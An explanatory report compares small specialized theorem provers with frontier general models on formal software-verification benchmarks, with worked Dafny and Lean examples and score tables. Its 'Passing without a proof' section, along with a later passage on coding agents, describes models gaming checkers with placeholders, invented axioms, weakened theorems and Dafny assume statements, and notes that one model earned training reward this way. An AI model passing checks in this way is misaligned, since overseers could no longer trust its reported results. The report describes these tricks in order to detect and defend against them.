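# Small specialized provers and frontier general models on software verification benchmarks

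## What the benchmarks ask and which systems are compared

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what it should. Someone states the requirement in a formal language, someone writes a proof that the program meets it, and a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects that proof. Computer scientists worked out the basic method in the late 1960s, but it has stayed expensive because a proof is often several times as long as the program and few people can write one. Large language models may change this. Researchers now have them write the proofs, and sometimes the program and the formal requirement too, and measure the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic rule for marking each answer.

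This report compares two kinds of system on these benchmarks. A specialized prover is a model or system trained mainly to produce formal proofs. A frontier general model is a leading laboratory's large general-purpose model, from a family such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, for which proof writing is one of many skills. Both have a longer record in competition mathematics than in software, and in mathematics some quite small specialized provers did better for a time than much larger general models. It is an open question whether the same ranking holds for software verification, and the answer matters to anyone choosing a model for that work.

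Most of the software benchmarks use one of four languages. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, in which the user writes an explicit proof and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Dafny and Verus are auto-active verifiers, in which the user annotates the code and the tool translates both code and annotations into logical formulas for an automatic solver. Dafny is its own programming language, while Verus works on Rust programs.

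### One program in Dafny and in Lean

A verification task consists of a specification, an implementation, and a proof. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do, usually a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. The implementation is the program, and the proof shows that the program meets the specification. Benchmarks differ in which parts they supply and which the model must write. When the model gets a specification and has to write both the program and the proof, researchers call the task vericoding.

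Here is a Dafny method that finds the largest element of an array:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
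  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array has at least one element. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no element exceeds `m` and that `m` is itself an element. Both parts of the postcondition are necessary. Without the second, a program that returned the sum of the elements' absolute values would also satisfy the specification.

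The `invariant` lines are the part of the proof that a human or a model has to supply. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny turns the annotated code into verification conditions, which are formulas that prove the program correct if they are all true. For this loop, the conditions are roughly that the invariants hold on entry, that one pass through the body preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition once the loop stops. The loop stops when `i` is at least `a.Length`, and one invariant is that `i` is at most `a.Length`, so the two are equal and the invariants about the first `i` elements apply to the whole array. Further conditions cover array indices and termination.

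An SMT solver, an automatic solver for formulas with arithmetic, arrays and similar theories, then checks each condition. Dafny in effect gives it the negation of the condition, and the solver looks for values that would make the negation true. If it proves there are none, the condition holds. If it finds a candidate counterexample or stops without an answer, Dafny reports an error at the corresponding line. This can happen even when the program is correct. Without the last invariant above, for example, Dafny rejects the method, because after a loop the verifier reasons only from what the invariants state. The solver can also fail to prove true formulas that contain "for all" and "exists", and then the author has to add an intermediate assertion or a lemma.

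In Lean the same task is a theorem. Write P for the precondition, C for the program and Q for the postcondition, and the claim has the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(x, C(x))". With lists in place of arrays:

```lean
def maxFrom (m : Int) : List Int → Int
  | []      => m
  | x :: xs => maxFrom (max m x) xs

def listMax : List Int → Int
  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => maxFrom x xs

theorem listMax_correct :
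    ∀ l : List Int, l ≠ [] →
      (∀ y ∈ l, y ≤ listMax l) ∧ listMax l ∈ l := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof, and most Lean benchmarks present tasks in this form. The function `maxFrom` carries a running maximum, so the proof writer first needs a lemma about it: for every starting value `m`, the result is at least `m` and at least every element of the list, and it is either `m` or one of those elements. This lemma serves as the loop invariant. Its proof is by induction on the list and must cover all `m` at once, because each recursive call changes `m`. The proof then splits into cases according to which of two numbers is larger, and the theorem follows from the lemma once the empty list is handled. Lean has automation for the arithmetic, so the difference from Dafny is one of degree, but the author of a Lean proof has to find and write far more of the argument.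 This is one plausible reason why scores on the same tasks differ between Dafny, Verus and Lean.

### Passing without a proof

A model gets credit for whatever the checker accepts, so the acceptance rules must exclude ways to pass without proving the original goal. The Lean file above proves nothing, but it compiles with a warning because it uses `sorry`, which lets people leave one part of a development unproved while they work on another. `admit` does the same. A model can also declare the goal as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and then cite it. Or it can change the theorem. If it replaces the conclusion of `listMax_correct` with `True`, the kernel will accept a one-word proof, but the original theorem remains unproved. Similar workarounds exist in Dafny, where an `assume` statement gives the solver a fact without justification and deleting an `ensures` line leaves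 less to prove.

Evaluators now check for all of this, with varying strictness. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) rejects any file with a placeholder or an added axiom, then uses a second language model to confirm that the theorem is still the original one. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan's LongCat team, 2026) needed such a check during training as well, to keep the model from earning reward with tampered theorems and invented axioms. The check compares the submission's syntax tree with that of the original statement. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) probably has the strictest procedure. It copies only the model's solution files into a fresh workspace, runs a tool to confirm that the statements and the benchmark's definitions are unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and replays successful proofs in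 a second, independent kernel.

Grading proofs requires some judgement even with good tools. Lean's `native_decide` settles a goal by running compiled code, so a proof that uses it depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) records that the evaluation company first rejected such proofs on its benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, then accepted them because its instructions to the models had forbidden only new axioms. The reversal changed the results of seven models by one task each.

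The care is worthwhile because of what a checked proof would offer for AI safety. Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) state in *LAMP* that a proof the kernel has verified is correct however it was generated. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) built a research programme around this kind of assurance in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose to equip an AI system with a model of the world it acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to that world model. If a checker accepts the proof, the proof's author need not be trustworthy, and could be a model whose developers suspect it of deception. More capability than the proof requires adds no assurance and may add risks, so the system of interest is the least capable one that suffices. A small model that does little except write proofs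 would be a good candidate. Users must still trust the specification and the checker. The checker is much smaller in Lean, where it is the kernel, than in Dafny, where the user relies on the translation into formulas and on the solver.

### Size and specialization

A model's size doesn't determine whether it is specialized, so "small" here means up to about 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whether or not the model is specialized. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialized prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, though the company also released a version with 7 billion. Goedel-Prover-V2, an academic model for Lean, comes in versions with 8 billion and 32 billion. Goedel-Code-Prover, which is specialized for proofs about programs, has 8 billion. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is small but general.

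Some systems are hard to classify as either small specialized provers or frontier general models. LongCat-Flash-Prover has 560 billion parameters but uses only about 27 billion of them at a time, so it needs a lot of storage but fairly little compute to run. Models with "mini" or "flash" in their names are general and cheaper than their makers' flagships, but their parameter counts can't be determined from the names alone. Some specialized provers are whole systems with several components. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) includes three of these, Aristotle, Axiom Prover and Seed-Prover 1.5, among the systems that rely on massive domain-specific fine-tuning.

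Specialized provers are not always small, which affects what a comparison can show. If DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, beats a general model, that is evidence for specialized training but not much evidence about small models. If an 8-billion-parameter prover loses to Claude, the cause could be its size, its training, or how the evaluators used it.

### Whole proofs, tree search and agents

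The way evaluators use a model turns out to matter a great deal. In whole-proof generation the model writes a complete proof in one output, without seeing the checker's response. In tree search the system builds the proof line by line: it proposes several next steps, has Lean apply each, and continues from the promising states. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, reading the checker's errors and revising its files. The program around the model, which supplies tools, search and retries, is the scaffold. (Some authors use "whole-proof" more loosely and include systems that rewrite a full proof after each round of errors; those count as agents here.)

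Requena and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent to see which parts of a scaffold matter. One model proposes a Lean proof, the compiler checks it, and the model gets back the errors and a page of its own notes, for up to 50 rounds. They tested the parts on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a Lean collection of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Without the loop, every general model they tried solved around 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts. Compiler feedback improved results the most, followed by the notes and then search through Lean's mathematical library. The scaffold also widened the gaps between models. Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini 3 models, which kept importing files from outdated versions of the library.

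### Counting attempts

Since models sample their outputs at random, a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. Evaluators often make more than k attempts and estimate the score with a formula from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, then

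pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n without replacement, are all failures. Say a model makes 10 attempts and 2 pass. For k = 1 the estimate is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. For k = 5 it is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The more obvious formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k would give 0.67 for k = 5, and on average it comes out too low.

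Pass@k is a fairer measure for proofs than for ordinary code because running a proof checker on 32 candidate proofs shows which ones pass. A programmer with 32 candidate programs still has to work out which one is right.

Papers differ more in what they count as an attempt. Requena and colleagues report pass@1 for an agent that can revise its proof up to 50 times in a single run. The LongCat team instead multiply the number of parallel attempts by the average number of tool calls and cap the product at 32. A pass@1 result can therefore use far more compute than a pass@32 result, so a comparison has to account for the compute budget as well as the k in pass@k.

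### The ranking in competition mathematics

In March 2026 the LongCat team published a broad comparison at pass@32. A selection, in per cent:

| Model | Kind | MiniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | general | 77.9 | 20.4 | 5.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | general | 76.6 | 19.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | general | 65.6 | 35.0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | general | 56.2 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
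| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | specialized | 75.6 | 23.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | specialized | 82.4 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | specialized | 78.3 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | specialized | 84.0 | 18.3 | 3.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | specialized | 84.6 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | specialized | 88.1 | 22.0 | 6.7 |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, whole proof | specialized | 84.4 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
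| LongCat-Flash-Prover, sketches and tools | specialized | 93.9 | 47.3 | 28.9 |

MiniF2F holds school-level competition problems and ProofNet undergraduate textbook exercises. The team concluded that general models do significantly worse than specialized provers, and that skill in formal proof does not readily emerge from general reasoning ability. On MiniF2F the numbers mostly bear this out. Elsewhere I would not lean on it: on ProofNet Claude Opus 4.5 beat every prover from outside the LongCat team, and on PutnamBench

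DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than all of them except Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. The conditions were also uneven, because the team ran most of the general models itself but took many of the provers' scores from their developers' reports. The team also warned that unstable access to the closed models may have distorted those models' results.

Among the specialized provers, size accounts for little of the difference in results. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on MiniF2F and PutnamBench, and the larger Kimina-Prover did slightly worse than the smaller one on PutnamBench. The method a prover uses matters more. LongCat-Flash-Prover's score on PutnamBench rose from 4.9% to 28.9%, at the same nominal budget, once it could split a theorem into lemmas and use Lean's feedback.

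General models gain at least as much from this treatment. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) reports proofs of all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. The agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model and no training for proofs. It could query Lean, search Lean's libraries, and consult other general models, chiefly Gemini 3 Pro for proofs in ordinary language, but it could not search the internet. The agent solved 4 problems without the ordinary-language proofs and 11 with them. It solved the last one when a separate sub-agent took on the problem's central lemma. The budget was about $50 for most problems, but roughly $300 and $1,000 for the two hardest.

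*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on the same 12 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B each solved none in 128 one-shot attempts per problem. The paper's own agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its only model, solved all 12, as did the specialized Axiom system, according to its makers. Aristotle solved 9. Another experiment, on 30 olympiad-style problems, suggests why general models benefit so much from a scaffold. Gemini went from 6 solved in 128 blind attempts to 11 with a single attempt and up to 20 revisions, while Goedel-Prover went from 3 to 2. With so few problems, the drop is not meaningful, but the lack of a gain is informative. That result may be specific to this feedback format, since Goedel-Prover's own self-correction mode raises its PutnamBench score from 6.7% to 8.6% in the LongCat team's table.

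PutnamBench has 672 problems, so its results are steadier than those from a set of twelve. The plain agent of Requena and colleagues, using Claude Opus 4.5, proved 54.7% of them in one run each, compared with 13.0% for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 184 attempts per problem and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 1,024. The agent had web access, which could have helped with old competition problems. Seed-Prover 1.5, a specialized system from ByteDance that also works as an agent, reached 87.9% with far more computation. On 25 August 2026 the company Logical Intelligence claimed in *Aleph prover* (2026) that its specialized system had proved all 672, at an average cost of $74 a problem and a maximum of $1,469. The company had fine-tuned the system to prove properties of code, and says its mathematical ability was a surprise. The system also found errors in 28 of the formal statements, and the benchmark's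 maintainers accepted the corrections.

Newer releases have overtaken the general models used in these Putnam runs. ProofBench, which draws its problems from textbooks and qualifying exams rather than competitions, has more recent results. On 29 October 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Aleph prover at 100%, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 99%, and Aristotle at 86%. The general models had up to 40 turns with library search and Lean, while the two specialized systems, Aleph prover and Aristotle, ran in their own scaffolds and could state helper lemmas separately. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.56 a problem and Aleph prover $9.35. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored 26%, and the small general model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 16%. Low scores are harder to interpret because many models used up their turns without submitting anything. DeepSeek V4 also scored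 16%, although nearly everything it submitted was correct.

Newer models still need the scaffold. Arnal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 230 theorems from advanced mathematics, each with a proof in ordinary language to translate. It completed 2.6% in one shot and 70.9% as an agent. The test did not include specialized provers, so it is not direct evidence about the ranking, but it shows that a one-shot score is a poor guide to how a general model performs as an agent.

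By late 2026, the pass@32 ranking no longer described the best specialized or general systems. Large specialized systems and frontier general models both solved nearly every problem in these collections when they ran as agents, while small specialized provers on their own were far behind.

Software adds a difficulty that competition problems mostly lack, because a program defines its own data types and functions, and no library has lemmas about them. A Putnam problem uses concepts that Lean's library already covers. Srinivasan and Patawar tested a similar difficulty in mathematics with 90 theorems about sequences of symbols, a subject absent from the library. Specialized provers proved between 1.1% and 8.9% of them, a general model without a scaffold proved 58.9%, and Srinivasan and Patawar's own agent proved 96.7%. They wrote both the test and the definitions behind it, so the exact figures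 should be read with some caution. Missing lemmas seem to explain a good part of small provers' difficulty. When Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, added the supporting results to the statements of classical theorems as explicit premises, pass@64 rose from 5.3% to 26.3% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and from 5.3% to 12.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2.

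## Proof obligations taken from existing software: NTP4VC

Verifiers such as Dafny leave people to handle the verification conditions that the automatic solver can't prove. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the NTP4VC benchmark in January to test whether language models could take over that work. The model receives a single verification condition and has to prove it in one of three proof assistants, Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. It doesn't write or annotate a program.

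### From a loop to a formula

A verifier produces these conditions with its verification condition generator, which works backwards through the code from what must be true at the end. For example, for Q to be true after the assignment `x := e`, Q with e in place of x must be true before it. An if-statement adds a case for each branch. The number of passes through a loop isn't known in advance, so the generator relies on an invariant that the programmer has supplied.

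Xu and colleagues illustrate this with binary search. In simplified notation, the program looks for the value v in a sorted array a:

```
l := 0;  u := length(a) - 1
while l <= u
  invariant  0 <= l  and  u < length(a)
  invariant  for every index i with a[i] = v:  l <= i <= u
  variant    u - l
do
  m := l + (u - l) / 2
  if a[m] < v       then l := m + 1
  else if a[m] > v  then u := m - 1
  else return m
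done
raise NotFound
```

I(l, u) means that both invariants hold, so l and u don't go past the ends of the array and every copy of v lies between them. The variant is a quantity that must shrink on each pass, which guarantees that the loop stops.

Take the branch where a[m] < v. It sets l to m + 1, and I(l, u) has to hold again afterwards, so the generator replaces l by m + 1 and gets this condition:

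```
sorted(a)  and  I(l, u)  and  l <= u  and  a[m] < v
   implies
I(m + 1, u)  and  0 <= u - l  and  u - (m + 1) < u - l

   where m = l + (u - l) / 2
```

The formula now contains only arithmetic and facts about an array, with no program. To prove the main part, suppose a[i] = v. The old invariant puts i between l and u. If i were at most m, then a[i] would be at most a[m] because the array is sorted. But a[m] is less than v in this branch, so a[i] could not equal v. So i is at least m + 1, as the new invariant requires. The branch for a[m] > v is similar. When the loop ends with l > u, no index can lie between them, so v is not in the array.

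Real conditions are much harder to read. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Linux kernel in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*. A loop converts hexadecimal text to binary, and one invariant is that the reading pointer is never before its starting point. This is almost trivially true, because the pointer moves forward two places on each pass. But the generator also has to model memory addresses, integer widths and bit operations, and even a simplified version of the resulting condition is about 25 lines long. The average condition in NTP4VC has 583 basic terms and 11 quantifiers ("for all" or "exists").

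### Building the benchmark

Xu and colleagues selected 600 conditions from more than 7,500 that they extracted from projects people had already verified with two established tools, Why3 and Frama-C. Why3 is a verification platform with its own programming language. Frama-C verifies C code, here by translating it for Why3.

Half of them concern short programs from a public gallery of Why3 proofs, such as sorting algorithms, balanced trees and problems from verification competitions. The other half come from eight bodies of C code totalling about 17,400 lines. Of these, 85 conditions come from the Linux kernel's library functions and 24 from its scheduler. Another 78 come from the linked-list library of Contiki, an operating system for small networked devices, and 21 from its memory allocator. C versions of algorithms in the C++ standard library account for 53, and the rest come from a drone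 autopilot's maths library (16), a small C library (14) and a parser for security certificates (9).

Since these projects had passed verification, automatic provers could already prove their conditions. Xu and colleagues made the conditions harder by deleting annotations that developers had added only to help the prover: intermediate assertions, lemmas, and instructions to apply a lemma. In their binary search example, they deleted the assertion that every element from l to m is less than v, so the prover has to derive this from the elements being sorted. On Why3's own example programs, the deletions cut the success rate of its strongest automatic strategy, which combines five provers, from about 99% to about 62%. Xu and colleagues then chose mostly conditions that this strategy failed to prove within ten minutes, so it proves only 22% of the final set.

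Xu and colleagues found too few native verification conditions in Lean for a benchmark, so they translated the Why3 formulas into all three proof assistants. They wrote about 800 translation rules for each target language and checked one another's work, rather than having a language model do the translation. Deleting the annotations should leave every condition provable in principle, but they don't guarantee that every condition is provable, because a bug in Why3, Frama-C or the translation could make one unprovable.

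### The January results

Xu and colleagues tested eight models (seven according to the paper's text, but eight in its results table). The models wrote whole proofs of up to 32,000 tokens without feedback from the proof assistant, which had ten minutes to check each proof. Each model had eight attempts per condition, except OpenAI's o4-mini, which had one because of its cost.

The table also includes two hammers. A hammer is a tool that passes a proof assistant's goal to automatic provers and rebuilds the proof they find. CoqHammer does this for Rocq and Sledgehammer for Isabelle. The three figures in each cell are the percentages solved at pass@1, pass@4 and pass@8:

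| System | Kind | Isabelle | Lean | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | general | 1.17 / – / – | 0.50 / – / – | 0.00 / – / – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | general | 1.34 / 4.32 / 6.25 | 0.50 / 1.00 / 1.67 | 0.50 / 2.67 / 3.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | general | 0.74 / 2.53 / 3.42 | 0.33 / 0.83 / 1.17 | 0.33 / 1.17 / 1.67 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | general | 1.19 / 2.08 / 3.13 | 0.67 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 2.17 / 3.33 |
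| K2-Think | general | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | specialized | – | 0.50 / 1.17 / 2.17 | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | specialized | – | 1.67 / 2.17 / 3.00 | – |
| Minilang | specialized | 2.08 / 7.29 / 11.46 | – | – |
| CoqHammer | hammer | – | – | 5.67 |
| Sledgehammer | hammer | 18.00 | – | – |

In Lean, the two specialized provers solved the most tasks after eight attempts, but led by only a handful. Out of 600 tasks, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 18 and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 13, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 7 for Qwen3-32B, 6 for the larger Qwen3 and none for K2-Think. If the results were independent samples, two equally good models would differ by as much as 18 to 10 almost one time in five. The gap of 13 to 7 between Goedel-Prover-V2 and Qwen3-32B, which both have 32 billion parameters, would arise about one time in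 four. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's lead over the two Qwen models passes the usual 5% threshold, but this is weak evidence because there are so many pairs to compare, and the model is far from small.

The models all attempted the same tasks, so knowing which tasks each one solved would allow a sharper test. For example, if DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved everything that DeepSeek-V3.1 did and eight more, the probability of such a result by chance would be below 1%. The published totals don't show which tasks each model solved, so they aren't enough for this test.

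No language model reached 4% in Lean or Rocq. In Isabelle, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 6.25% and Minilang, a model trained on a simplified proof language for Isabelle, reached 11.46%. Minilang's lead may not be due to specialized training alone, because its proofs can call Sledgehammer. It still did worse than Sledgehammer alone. These Isabelle comparisons are approximate, because most of the models' percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 672 rather than 600. In Rocq, CoqHammer solved 34 conditions and the best language model solved 20 with eight attempts, a borderline difference. With one attempt, no model solved more than 5.

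The hammers' lead should be interpreted cautiously, because Xu and colleagues chose the mix of conditions to give automatic provers a success rate of 20 to 25%. Sledgehammer uses four of the five provers in Why3's strategy, so its score of 18% is roughly as expected. A different mix could have produced a very different score. The models' scores are more informative. The models failed on most conditions, including most of the about 130 that were easy enough for Why3's provers to prove unaided.

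Hammers did better on the C code, where the two hammers together solved 27% of the conditions, than on the gallery programs, where they solved 11%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying provers, whose developers optimized them for industrial verification. They also report 7 conditions that language models solved and hammers didn't, which would be an argument for combining language models with hammers, as some of the later work in Rocq does. I put little weight on that figure because it depends on all the models together having solved 34 conditions, and Minilang and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved more than that in Isabelle alone.

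### Errors and missing definitions

Many of the failures were mistakes in syntax or naming that had little to do with logic. At least 24% of the Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors, such as the mismatched brackets DeepSeek-V3.1 produced in a long formula about balanced trees. At least 9% of the Isabelle attempts failed because they referred to facts or constants that don't exist. In Rocq, o4-mini often tried to prove an entire condition with a command called `why3`, which Rocq doesn't have. Both percentages are lower bounds because the checker stops at the first error. A model that could read the error messages would probably have corrected many of these mistakes.

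Goedel-Prover-V2 failed in a different way. More than 64% of its Lean proofs contained long runs of steps that only renamed existing hypotheses. Xu and colleagues suggest that the conditions were too complex for the model and too different from the mathematics in its training data. The prompts may also have contributed, because the paper's templates give general models the library files that define a project's functions and data types, but give the two Lean provers only the goal and its immediate context. In the published example of this failure, the step depends, according to the prover's own comments, on the actual definition of a predicate. If the prompt omitted that definition, the prover had little chance, and the table understates what it can do. The prover can prove some theorems about programs, since its 8-billion-parameter version solved 39.56% of the 857 Lean theorems of this kind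 in *VeriBench-FTP* at pass@32.

### Later runs with agents

The general models in the January test were not the strongest of their time, and none of them had tools. In March 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested agents that could use Rocq on the 300 conditions from C code. All the agents used GPT-5.2 and had 10 minutes or 100 steps per condition. AutoRocq solved 40 and Copra solved 31. Both are existing agents that build a proof step by step from Rocq's responses. CoqHammer solved 38 in the same time, so a general model with only Rocq's feedback to help it did about as well as the hammer. CoqHammer had solved just 34 in the whole benchmark in January, so its score evidently depends on the setup too.

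Zhao and colleagues' own agent, LemmaNet, solved 66. It has access to the annotated C code as well as the generated condition. The model first writes and proves a short version of the property in terms of the source code. It then compares this with the generated condition, proposes lemmas to connect the two, and revises them when they don't fit. In the hexadecimal example, the short version states that an address that is not before the starting point is still not before it after moving forward by two. Two lemmas about addresses are then enough to prove the generated condition. The short version may misrepresent the program, but this can't make the final result wrong because Rocq still checks a proof of the original condition. Without the analysis of the source code, the agent solved only 48. CoqHammer still complemented the agents, proving 26 conditions that none of them did out of a total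 of 941 in this benchmark and another set of C conditions.

By October the picture in Lean was completely different. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, ran three general models on the first 300 conditions in alphabetical order, with a limit of $30 per condition. Each model worked in its maker's ordinary coding agent and also in CoCo-Prover, a scaffold that the researchers built for proofs about programs:

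| Model | Coding agent | CoCo-Prover | CoCo-Prover's cost per solved condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 85.3% | 89.3% | $0.90 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 79.7% | 94.7% | $2.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.0% | 95.0% | $0.41 |

CoCo-Prover records which goals are open and which lemmas they depend on. At each step, the model can run Lean's rule-based automation, which needs no model calls, write a proof directly, propose a lemma that several goals could share, or check whether a goal has become false or would take too many resources, and backtrack if so. Yao and colleagues don't count proofs that rely on an axiom the model added. This matters because their coding agents sometimes added axioms or weakened the theorem.

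An ordinary coding agent with GPT-5.6-Terra solved 85% of its conditions, in the language where no model had solved more than 3% in January. It had a newer model, access to Lean and a much larger budget, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The alphabetical selection may also have favoured some projects, but this is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, and Why3's own provers could solve only 22% of the full set. The result also leaves little concern about unprovable conditions in this half of the benchmark, since at most 15 of the 300 can be unprovable.

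In an ordinary coding agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved fewer than half as many conditions as GPT-5.6-Terra, but in CoCo-Prover it solved slightly more than GPT-5.6-Terra, at less than half the cost per solved condition. A good scaffold apparently made up for a large difference between general models on this task. It might also help a small specialized prover catch up, but Yao and colleagues didn't test one. For Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, this leaves only the January scores, which came from single outputs without feedback and perhaps without the necessary definitions.

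## Proving given programs correct: VERINA and CLEVER

VERINA and CLEVER, two Lean benchmarks from 2025, include the program itself, which NTP4VC's conditions leave out. The theorem to prove is that a short function, about the size of a programming exercise, meets its specification on every valid input. The tasks resemble the competition problems on which specialized provers did well, because they are written in Lean and have one main theorem per program. Among software benchmarks, these are therefore where the ranking from mathematics seems most likely to hold.

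### What each benchmark supplies

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 tasks, each with an English description, a program, a precondition, a postcondition and tests. The median program has 9 lines and the longest has 38. An evaluator can ask a model for the program, the specification or the proof, alone or in combination. In the proof task, the model gets everything except the proof. Lean checks the proof, and a placeholder counts as a failure.

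Ye and colleagues translated 108 of the 189 tasks from collections of verified Dafny programs. The other 81 come from students in a course on theorem proving and program verification, who picked problems from sites such as LeetCode and formalized them in Lean. The students' tasks were much harder for the models. The researchers wrote proofs for only 46 tasks, so for the rest, the evidence that the program meets its specification was manual review and passed tests. Some of the programs were later found not to meet their specifications.

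CLEVER has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises by Chen and colleagues. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes CLEVER's two stages. In the first, the model writes a specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to a reference specification. In the second, it receives the reference specification, writes a program, and proves that the program meets that specification.

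CLEVER therefore has no task that tests proof alone. Only 43 of its entries came with a program when Sosso and colleagues ran their first experiments, so anyone who wants such a test has to use those entries or supply the missing programs. Writing the program adds work for the model, but it also lets the model choose a program that is easy to verify.

### Removing one element from an array

One of VERINA's easier tasks is to remove the element at position k from an array. In simplified form:

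```lean
def removeAt (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Array Int :=
  s.eraseIdx! k

theorem removeAt_correct (s : Array Int) (k : Nat)
    (h : k < s.size) :
    (removeAt s k).size = s.size - 1 ∧
    (∀ i, i < k → (removeAt s k)[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
    (∀ i, k ≤ i → i < (removeAt s k).size →
      (removeAt s k)[i]! = s[i + 1]!) := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `h` is the precondition that position k exists. The postcondition requires that the result is one element shorter, the elements before k are unchanged, and the later elements have moved one place to the left. If the array is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k is 2, counting from zero, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. VERINA's tests also include wrong answers that the specification has to reject. In this example, [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before k, and [1, 2, 4, 4] has the wrong last element.

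To prove the theorem, a model can first replace `removeAt` with its definition, which turns the goal into one about Lean's library function `eraseIdx!`. Since k is a valid position, the function removes an element, and a library lemma gives the new length. By another lemma, element i of the result is element i of s if i is less than k, and element i + 1 of s otherwise. The proof still has to show that each lookup is in range before this lemma applies, because `s[i]!` returns a default value when i is out of range. For the second part, i < k and k < s.size together give i < s.size − 1, so i is a valid position in the shorter array. The reasoning is simple, but the model has to give the lemmas' exact names and match the form in which Lean states them.

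A program with its own recursive function needs a more involved proof. Another VERINA task removes every copy of a given number from a list. The program uses a recursive helper, and the postcondition is that the result equals what Lean's built-in `filter` would return. As with `maxFrom` earlier, the prover has to find a lemma about the helper, here that it agrees with `filter` on every list, and prove it by induction and a case split. OpenAI's o4-mini first tried direct induction and automatic simplification, which failed. It wrote the lemma and the case split on its 24th attempt, after 23 rounds of error messages from Lean.

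### The first scores

Ye and colleagues tested ten general models from 2024 and 2025 and two specialized provers, giving each five samples per task and no feedback from Lean. The best general model, OpenAI's o3, proved 4.9% of the tasks in one trial, or about 9 of 189. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 11.2%, or about 21, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B also beat every general model. Both provers are small by this report's definition, so the first ranking on VERINA matched the one from competition mathematics. The comparison was also fairer than most because every model had the same number of attempts.

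Ye and colleagues treated the provers and the general models the same except for the prompt. Both provers scored 0% with the general models' prompt because the evaluation software couldn't read the format of their answers, so Ye and colleagues gave the provers their own prompt templates. An evaluator who runs a specialized prover in a scaffold built for general models could easily get a misleading score of zero.

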